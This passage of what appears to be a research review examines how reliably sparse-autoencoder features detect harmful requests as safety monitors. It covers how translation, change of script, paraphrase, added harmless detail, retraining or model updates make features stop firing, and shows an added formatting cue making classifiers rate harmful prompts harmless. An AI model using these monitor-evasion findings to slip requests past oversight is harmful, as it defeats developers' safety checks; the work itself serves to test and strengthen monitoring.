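Competition can also affect a JumpReLU SAE during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that training sets a feature's threshold by how much reconstruction error the feature removes at that threshold, and that this amount depends on which other features are active. If those features already supply most of what the feature would add, training raises its threshold, and the feature will then miss weak cases even in texts where the others are inactive.

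Separate thresholds seem to have an advantage over a shared one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs gave similar results at a low L0, but classifiers built on JumpReLU features did much better at a high L0. With BatchTopK's shared threshold, some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely at an L0 of 750. The researchers suspect that JumpReLU does better because each feature can have its own suitable threshold.

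Unlike ranking, a fixed threshold is sensitive to the overall scale of the scores. Suppose an unusual format halved every feature's score. A TopK SAE would activate the same features, because their ranking would not change. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature with a threshold of 0.5 whose score fell from 0.8 to 0.4 would stop firing. A similar problem appeared when *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the scores during training. The target was an average of 256 active features, but at the two noisiest settings the JumpReLU SAEs had only 122 and 203. The TopK SAEs kept the number fixed by design, but the noise changed which features they selected. This is indirect evidence about monitors, because the noise was part of training.

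Whichever rule an SAE uses, a developer can check how far a feature's score is above the cutoff on known examples of the danger, without needing new text. A feature that only just fires on those examples is likely to miss many reworded versions of them.

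## Whether firing carries over to new wording, domains and retrained autoencoders

A reworded sentence is still close to the original. A monitor in use will also receive requests in other languages, on other subjects, or with a dangerous idea surrounded by harmless details. Its developer may update the model or train a new SAE. Any of these changes could stop a feature from firing.

### Changing the script, language or wording

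Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested several surface changes one at a time. Serbian allows a test of script alone because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each. A language model wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

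To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that fire on both texts divided by the number that fire on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose 20 features fire on each text and 15 of those features fire on both. Then 25 features fire on at least one text, and the index is 15/25, or 0.60. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

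| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 23% |

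The last column converts each index into the approximate share of one text's features that also fire on the other, assuming both texts activate the same number of features. The figures are averages over all the model's layers. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, so many features there respond to something that stays the same when the words and script change completely. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern with less overlap, including 0.48 for a change of script.

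A smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), had already suggested that script matters less than wording. Across five Gemma 3 models, the same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script. Changing both script and wording lowered the overlap to 0.47, and unrelated sentences in the two scripts scored 0.28. Script mattered less in larger models, with the overlap between scripts rising from 0.50 at 270 million parameters to 0.65 at 27 billion.

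A difference of 0.04 is small for a set of 30 sentences, and a paraphrase, unlike a change of alphabet, can slightly change the meaning. The larger study found a wider gap in the same direction, although it tested alphabet changes in Serbian and rewording in English. On this evidence, switching only the alphabet of a request would usually change fewer of the active features than rewording it.

### Why a monitor can fail when most features carry over

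Even at the highest overlap in the table, about one in six of the features that fire on one version of a request does not fire on the other. If 20 features fire on each version and 17 of them are shared, the index is 17/23, or 0.74. The "harmful request" feature could be one of the three that fire only on the first version, and a monitor that checks only that feature would then miss the second.

The average also hides failures of rare features. If a feature fires on three of the 300 sentences but never on their Cyrillic versions, the average index falls by less than 0.001. Some of the shared features carry little information about content, since even unrelated sentences in English and Russian have some in common. The overlap also does not match people's sense of similarity very well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports almost no correlation between the overlap and human judgments of how typical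 something is of its category, such as a robin or a penguin among birds.

Karne therefore also followed individual features, starting with those that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Their Neuronpedia labels had to describe a topic rather than a language or a spelling. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

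| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed more than a third of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences, nearly five times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature labelled "musical instruments" fired on instructions for using a violin bow in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The rarer a kind of text is online, the more often the features missed it. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic. Rarity could plausibly explain the misses, but four kinds of text are too few to establish that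 it does.

The feature selection favours English and Russian in these figures, because every feature had already fired on another version of the sentence in those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper bound. But the selection also excluded features that failed to carry over from English to Russian. A developer who picks a feature using only English examples might pick one of these, and it could miss more Serbian text than the table suggests. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used to select the features.

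Borderline firings probably don't explain the Serbian misses. At layer 31, a typical active feature's score was 1.67 times its threshold, so it would have to fall by 40% before the feature stopped firing. Only about 12% of firings were within 10% of the threshold.

Some of the misses reflect problems with the labels more than with the features. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted their feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" didn't fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. When it fired on the other versions, it may have been responding to something other than emergency preparedness. The table therefore measures how well firing carries over between languages, not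 the recall of the labelled concepts.

The test also measures firing only at the last token. A monitor that reads every token could detect the feature earlier in the sentence, but a feature that fires on many tokens could raise more false alarms.

Features related to safety may carry over less well than others. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), features associated with harmful content generally overlapped less across languages than those associated with harmless content. The overlap for harmful content was at most 0.081 in the late layers of a Llama model, but it was much higher in a Qwen model, reaching 0.515 for Arabic and Russian. Choosing a layer also involves a trade-off, because features in Llama and Gemma overlapped most across languages in the middle layers, while the safety signal was strongest in late ones. Karne's miss rates for Serbian also rose with depth, so a developer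 should not choose a layer by its results in English alone.

### Adding harmless details to a dangerous idea

Someone can also add words to a text without changing the dangerous ones, so a reliable feature for an idea should keep firing when the text brings in a second, compatible idea. *Beyond a Bag of Features* defines a stricter property, "union consistency", which requires the features active for two ideas together to be exactly those active for either idea alone. The paper tests union consistency on artificial data and runs a related but different test on language models.

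The artificial data are vectors built from known directions, each standing for one concept. The researchers trained SAEs on sums of these directions, then recorded which features fired on each of two concepts separately and which fired on their sum. In a small version with 50 dimensions, typically 80–100% of the expected features still fired on the sum. When some didn't, unexpected features rarely fired in their place. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions, SAEs with far fewer features than concepts did badly, but wider ones mostly passed. In this setting, then, SAEs can usually represent two concepts together without losing either.

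The test on language models begins with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and adds up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel", instead of presenting two ideas separately. The researchers ran 200 such series on models with up to 27 billion parameters and recorded which features fired on the noun each time. Typically, 20–60% of the features that fired on the noun without adjectives stopped firing on it when adjectives were added. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers.

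These results can both be right. In the artificial data, the combined vector is exactly the sum of the two separate ones, so any lost feature is a failure of the SAE. In a language model, the activation vector at "shovel" reflects whatever the model has computed from both "yellow" and "shovel". A feature may stop firing because the model no longer represents that property at that point. The 20–60% figure therefore includes changes in what the model represents as well as SAE failures.

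To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. When these features dropped out, about 80% scored near zero on the noun and few scored strongly negative. This looks more like a fading signal than one opposed by something else. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it. TopK SAEs can't have perfect union consistency in any case, because once k features are active, a new one can fire only by replacing another.

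A monitor that reads one layer might therefore miss a dangerous noun because of harmless words in front of it. Also reading earlier layers could recover some of these cases, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would add. The loss may be smaller for the features a developer would choose to monitor. Some of the lost features may represent grammar, such as a noun directly after "a", and should stop firing when an adjective comes between the two words. The lost features also had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active. A direct test would add harmless details to known dangerous requests and track only the monitored features across every token.

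### Moving to another kind of problem

The same concept can also look quite different from one subject to another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied "answerability", meaning whether a question can be answered with the information available. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, to find features in Gemma 2 that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They then tested those features on other datasets:

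- IDK, which has questions in the same style as SQuAD
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which ask about a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person, who is either a well-known actor or someone with an invented name

The best features were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. Results on other datasets were mixed. At the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, but the features did badly on BoolQ. Some features also did well on the questions about actors, where the probe did badly. The probe's advantage on SQuAD did not reliably carry over to new datasets, where its accuracy varied considerably depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on.

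When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found an SAE feature with an accuracy above 80%. But these were often different features from the ones they had found with SQuAD. A developer who selects a feature using one kind of dangerous request may likewise overlook the feature needed for another kind, and may have no way to identify it without labelled examples of that kind. Using up to five features together improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not clearly beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Classifiers for harmful requests and bioweapons questions, which can use many more features, have also given conflicting results on unfamiliar inputs.

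These failures may not involve a single concept. The model may represent an undefined variable, an unfamiliar name and a passage that lacks an answer separately, even though people can call all three "unanswerable". If so, a feature that fires only on incomplete passages is reliable but narrower than its label.

The accuracies may also overstate how well an alarm that relies on firing would work. The main results use scores from before the activation rule, which can be informative even when a feature does not fire. When Heindrich and colleagues used activations after the rule, they found fewer useful features, though some still transferred well.

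The researchers tried five other versions of the instructions around the passage, such as "Review this content and answer the question below", and neither the features nor the probe seemed sensitive to the changes. This is a much milder change than rewriting the whole text, because the passage and the question stayed the same.

### Training the autoencoder again

A random number generator, initialised with a number called the seed, sets the SAE's starting weights. A feature that appears only with a particular seed is a weak basis for a monitor, since the next version of the SAE may not contain it.

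Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often features reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data, changing only the starting weights. They compared the decoder directions of one SAE's features with those in each of the other 95, and counted a feature as reappearing if the other SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The reappearance probability is

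p = SAEs with a matching feature / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Another 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Unstable features were more likely than stable ones to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32%. Unstable features also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the difference in how often they fire.

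This is somewhat reassuring, because a developer would be more likely to monitor a topic or an intention than a word fragment. But unstable features fire less often, which is a concern if the danger is rare. The experiment doesn't show whether a rare feature with a clear meaning is as stable as a common one.

A retrained SAE usually still captures the information in an unstable feature. Together, the unstable features of one SAE cover much the same region of activation space as those of another, but they divide it differently, just as any position on a map can be described equally well using north and east or northeast and northwest. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 concepts had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Features for the 80 reappeared almost every time, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a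 monitored feature belongs to such a region, the retrained SAE may spread its role over several features, and the old label would not fit any of them.

The share of unstable features depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE with k = 80 and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 both explained about 90% of the variance, but 11.8% of the TopK features were unstable, compared with 3.8% of the JumpReLU ones. In TopK SAEs, the share rose steadily with k, from 5.3% at k = 32. Ordinary ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well.

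To improve stability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and nearly the usual reconstruction quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing how a single SAE is trained makes the dictionaries from different seeds significantly more alike. It also cites evidence that the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, came from starting every run with the same weights.

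Stability across seeds clearly distinguishes a trained model from a random one, unlike interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable. A feature that reappears across seeds is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned.

Matching features may still fire on different texts. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and the matching ignored the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. All the runs also used the same data in the same order, so an SAE retrained on new data would probably have fewer matches.

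### Whether more training data makes features reproducible

Training on more data reduces the share of unstable features but apparently does not eliminate them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share fell at first as training grew from 10 million tokens, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. For each design, they matched the features of smaller runs to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Their criterion was stricter than the one for seeds. The encoder and the decoder each had to pick out the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no two features could share a partner. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

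| Training tokens | BatchTopK features with a strict match | ReLU features with a strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

SAEs trained on 25 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. If a developer stopped training when reconstruction levelled off, most of the SAE's features could therefore still change with more data. The developer would not have detected this from absorption or the accuracy of single-feature classifiers, because neither improved consistently with more data.

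A looser match can be misleading. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but only 2% met the strict criterion. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU features, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner from the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code. A developer who automatically copied the label from the first feature to the second would have ended up monitoring the wrong topic.

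The experiment varies the amount of data but not the seed, so it doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree. The runs may have shared their starting weights. In two of the three published examples, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If the runs did share starting weights, SAEs with different seeds would probably match less well than the table suggests.

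If the language model hasn't changed, a developer can avoid these problems by keeping the old feature. A JumpReLU feature needs only its own encoder weights, bias and threshold to fire as before, so it can stay in use alongside a new SAE. A developer who wants to replace it can start by looking for a new feature with a similar direction, but should also run both features on the same dangerous and harmless texts to see where their firing differs.

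### Keeping the autoencoder when the model changes

Training an SAE for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, applied an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o to versions that had received further training. *DLM-Scope* (2026) provides some evidence that this works. It compares SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion. Both SAEs had nearly the same effect on the instruction-tuned model's loss in every layer tested except the deepest. But this test measures the reconstruction as a whole, and one feature could change without affecting it much.

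Feature activations can change considerably while the model's raw activations seem almost the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and applied the original SAEs to each. In the copy trained on refusals of harmful requests, the raw activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original model's, but the feature activations had a similarity of only 0.71. In the copy trained on a logical reasoning task, the similarities were 0.96 and 0.56. Earlier layers changed less, with feature similarities of about 0.9 at layer 7.

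Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which is enough to move many scores across their thresholds. The similarity of the feature activations doesn't show how many features stopped firing, because it also falls when features only become stronger or weaker. The change may also be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset. A developer therefore can't tell from an average over the dictionary whether the monitored feature still works. Further training on safety may be especially likely to affect features related to safety.

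Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to reduce the computation it needs, can more directly stop features from firing. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B cut the average number of active features per token by 60%, from 11.4 to 4.5. The SAE still reconstructed the activations fairly well, with unexplained variance rising from 1.1% to 7.7%. Another pruning method, Wanda, raised the unexplained variance to only 2.4% when it removed the same share of weights.

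A developer can look for such losses by running the same texts through the old and new models and listing those on which the monitored feature no longer fires. Replacing the feature with a linear probe wouldn't remove the need for this check, since further training often makes existing probes unreliable too, as Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

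## Whether many features together make up for single misses

A monitor can use many features instead of one. If the "harmful request" feature fails to fire on a question about nerve agents, features for toxic chemicals or for avoiding the police may still fire, and a classifier that reads all of them could flag the question. A developer could tolerate features that each miss many harmful requests, as long as they don't all miss the same ones.

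### How an SAE probe is built

An SAE gives a separate list of feature activations for every token, so the developer first has to reduce each text to one list, a step called pooling. Max-pooling keeps the highest activation that each feature reaches anywhere in the text:

h_i = max over tokens t of z_i(t)

Last-token pooling uses only the activations on the final token, where the model may have gathered what it has computed about the whole text.

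The next step is to choose k features. Kantamneni and colleagues compare each feature's average over the positive training examples with its average over the negative ones:

d_i = |mean of h_i over positives − mean of h_i over negatives|

They keep the k features with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to them:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w_i h_i)))

Training sets the weights w_i and the constant b, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

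Such a probe can undo the effect of absorption. In the spelling example, the "starts with S" feature had an activation of 1 on "snake" but 0 on "short", where the "short" feature fired instead. With a weight of 4 on each feature and b = −2, a probe gives both words an 88% probability of starting with S, and gives 12% to a word that activates neither feature. Because of absorption, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

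The remedy works only if "short" is among the training examples, because otherwise nothing in training would give the "short" feature a positive weight. Similarly, a probe for harmful requests can't learn to use a nerve-agent feature from examples that never mention nerve agents.

The benefit also depends on how much the misses overlap. If three features each missed 15% of dangerous requests, all three would miss only about 0.3% of them if the misses were independent, but still 15% if they all failed on the same requests. Shared causes of failure, such as an unfamiliar script or a change to the model, push the combined miss rate towards 15%.

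### How many features it takes

Smith and colleagues tested detectors of harmful requests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests and put alarming text in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in that text. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. To test the detectors on unfamiliar inputs, they used another 3,850 examples with different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

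A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes that combined five or more features closed most of the gap, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training set. These SAE probes were nearly perfect on new requests of the familiar kind but clearly weaker on unfamiliar ones.

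Combining features made up for most of what single features missed, but did so less reliably when the requests changed. The linear probe was already almost perfect, so the experiment could show that SAE probes were worse but could hardly show that they were better. In the answerability study, using up to five features also helped on familiar questions, but it did not clearly beat the best single feature on others.

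Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting ungrammatical sentences to guessing which headlines had made a newspaper's front page. They used 16 features for probes that people could interpret and 128 for more accurate ones. Probes did better with more features and with SAEs that had a higher L0, while SAE width made little difference. In ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for only 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score on new data.

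A probe with 128 features is also hard to read, because a reviewer would have to judge whether 128 weights together justify its output. Bricken and colleagues built readable decision trees on features, but the trees were less accurate than their logistic regressions, even when they were five splits deep.

A large dictionary can also supply useful features by chance. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random SAEs. In one with a random encoder, the best of 73,728 features separated two classes with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for a fully trained SAE. A developer has little reason to expect a feature that matches the training examples by accident to work on other inputs.

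### What the autoencoder has already discarded

Some of the shortfall may arise before anyone chooses features. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes' AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which would put it at about 0.95 on the unfamiliar requests. A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, while a detector at 0.95 does so in about one in 20.

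The discarded information seems to matter mostly when the requests change. Losing it doesn't set a strict limit on SAE probes, because a probe that reads each feature separately has more freedom than one that reads their weighted sum. But a probe with 20 features can use only a small part of that freedom.

The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, because their training text was formatted as chat prompts but included no replies from the chat model. Training the SAEs further on real chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. Several variations made no clear difference, including training from scratch on chats and adding the probe's examples to the SAE's training data.

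The same extra training reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, so it may have helped mainly by sorting the information into more useful features rather than by preserving more of it. On this evidence, better training data is at best a partial fix.

Bricken and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the residual, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding that classifier's prediction to the features closed the gap wherever features had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. One possible reason is that the SAE's sparsity penalty makes features fire too weakly, which leaves a little of every feature in the residual.

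A monitor could use both the autoencoder's reconstruction and the residual, but then some of its alarms would come from the residual, which nobody can interpret. The two add up to the original activation vector, so a developer who needs both for accuracy could train a probe on the raw activations instead.

Newer SAE designs have not clearly solved the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes on eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight, statistically insignificant improvement over time. Linear probes also beat the best SAE features on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where every concept is a single direction. The vagueness of concepts such as harmful intent therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

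### Reading the whole text or only its last token

The early case for SAE probes depended partly on pooling. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts about biology, then tested them on other synthetic prompts and on prompts written by people. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text. With max-pooling, classifiers using SAE features matched or slightly beat those using raw activations on the synthetic prompts.

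On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better than features, and reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, so the classifier may have learned quirks of the synthetic text. The gap between raw activations and features is small, but it matters because a monitor has to work on prompts written by people, which may differ from anything a language model would write for a training set.

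Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison also pooled raw activations poorly. Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each number in the activation vector across tokens. This makes sense for features, because each one is supposed to mean something by itself. But a single number in a raw activation vector usually has no meaning by itself, and combining maxima from different tokens produces a vector that the model never computed.

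A better way to pool raw activations is to let the probe learn which tokens deserve attention. If x_t is the activation vector on token t, the probe's score is

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v)

a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The learned vector v determines what the probe detects, and q determines how much each token counts. The weights a_t add up to 1.

| SAE probe | Competing probes on raw activations | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
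|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the gain from max-pooling and the later loss to better baselines each involve only a few datasets. Pooled features still beat the better baselines on some datasets, and a developer whose task resembles one of those might do better with an SAE probe.

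The effect of pooling also depends on the task. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling worked only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's turn. They suspect that Gemma aggregates information about harm at that marker. In a long prompt about biology, the relevant details may be scattered over many tokens, which could explain why pooling helped more in the Anthropic experiment.

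Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for every feature in the dictionary. On jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, their classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, averaged over the two classes. The classifiers often beat a linear probe and a classifier that counts words.

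The linear probe in that comparison read only the last token, which Kantamneni and colleagues single out as a weakness. They also tried replacing activations with zeros and ones and found no significant benefit. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both teams tested pooled features. The studies still differ in their datasets, classifiers and choice of features. Measuring how much each difference matters would require varying one at a time on the same data, with the same labels and the same amount of tuning for each kind of probe.

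### When examples are scarce, mislabelled or unfamiliar

The four difficult conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues most expected SAE probes to help were:

- **Few examples:** between 2 and 1,024 in the training set
- **Uneven classes:** positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** eight datasets with changes such as translation, altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures

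Their baselines were strong. Besides logistic regression, a developer without an SAE could choose from four other methods, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings for each. An SAE probe still scored best on validation data for up to 40 datasets in the first two conditions, but there was no average gain on new data. In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

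All the tests used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which the team chose because the baselines did best there. Another layer might represent some of the concepts more cleanly and suit SAE probes better. A fuller comparison would let each method use its best layer.

The researchers also checked whether SAE probes failed on unfamiliar inputs because they relied on misleading features. For three tasks, they had a language model rank the eight most useful features by relevance, based on their descriptions, and then dropped the least relevant. Marks proposed a similar test with a person instead of a language model. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight.

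These gains were much smaller than the loss from the change of inputs. The "living room" feature, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Its description was right, so a careful reader would have kept the feature, and the probe would still have failed.

Bricken and colleagues had found the reverse on translated and encoded prompts, where their feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. In one example, rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message spelling changed its classification by the raw-activation classifier but not by the feature classifier.

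Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this conflict. A probe for the phrase "living room" can succeed in training with one feature that responds only to English. Biological weapons are a broader subject, so a prompt about them may activate dozens of features, some of which should still fire when the prompt is translated. The Anthropic SAE was also trained on large amounts of biology text. But the positive result comes from one dataset, and the same poor pooling may have weakened the raw activation results there. The result is a good reason to test SAE probes on translated requests, but not enough to assume they will do better.

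Both kinds of probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a test in which the training data pairs concept A with B and B with C, but never A with C. When the model has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, a linear probe can fit the training data well and still fail badly on the missing pair. The SAEs also failed, because they had not recovered the underlying concepts. Sparse coding succeeded in the paper's demonstration. It searches for the best few directions separately for each input, which takes more computation than using one encoder for all inputs, as an SAE does.

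A monitor could face the same problem when a known danger first appears in a known disguise. The evidence comes from artificial data, so it doesn't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that a developer should keep some combinations out of the training set and test the probe on them.

### Finding faults in the training data

A probe that combines many features can still be wrong if its training examples contain a misleading pattern. Bricken and colleagues found an academic-formatting feature that fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Removing the feature and retraining lowered the scores on several synthetic datasets but made no difference on the human-written one. Some of the probe's apparent skill therefore came from a pattern in the synthetic data.

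The researchers then added text that activates this feature to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same false association, although this was not apparent from its weights. When the researchers looked for a similar weakness by reading the examples behind the largest raw-activation weights, what they found was far less effective.

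This is good evidence that features can help a developer audit any kind of monitor. It also shows a risk of pooling many features. An alarm based on one feature misses only when that feature fails to fire, but a probe with negative weights can also miss because an extra feature fires and cancels out the evidence of danger. A developer could forbid negative weights on features unrelated to harm, although this might reduce accuracy.

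Kantamneni and colleagues used both an SAE feature and an ordinary probe to find a spurious pattern in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the team ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

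Features also helped reveal wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature kept firing on sentences that were labelled grammatical but plainly weren't. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on raw activations also identified many of the mislabelled sentences.

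On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, though, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, which in turn clearly beat logistic regression. Nobody had trained the feature on the faulty labels, so it had less opportunity to fit their errors. All the methods were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences that were originally labelled correctly. A developer could use such a feature to find labels worth checking and then train an ordinary probe on the corrected data.

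### Detecting danger without examples of it

All of these probes need labelled examples of the danger, and for a new kind of attack there may be none. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, avoid this by modelling only safe behaviour and flagging whatever looks unusual. This is the best recent case for using many features together. Their simpler method has five steps:

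1. Run safe examples through the model and record the SAE's feature activations on the last token of each response. The researchers had about 206,000 examples per model and used four-fifths of them to build the detector.
2. Sort these examples into clusters, so that similar patterns of activation are together, and compute each cluster's average.
3. Count how often each feature fires on safe examples and keep only the most frequent ones, typically 1–2% of the dictionary.
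4. For a new response, find the cluster with the nearest average and add up the differences from it on the features that were kept.
5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The total in the fourth step is

s(x) = Σ over kept features i of |z_i(x) − μ_c,i|

where μ_c,i is the average activation of feature i in the nearest cluster c. Suppose the detector keeps three features, whose averages in some cluster are 2.0, 0.5 and 0. A response with activations of 1.8, 0.6 and 0 scores 0.3. One with activations of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 scores 3.5 and looks much more unusual.

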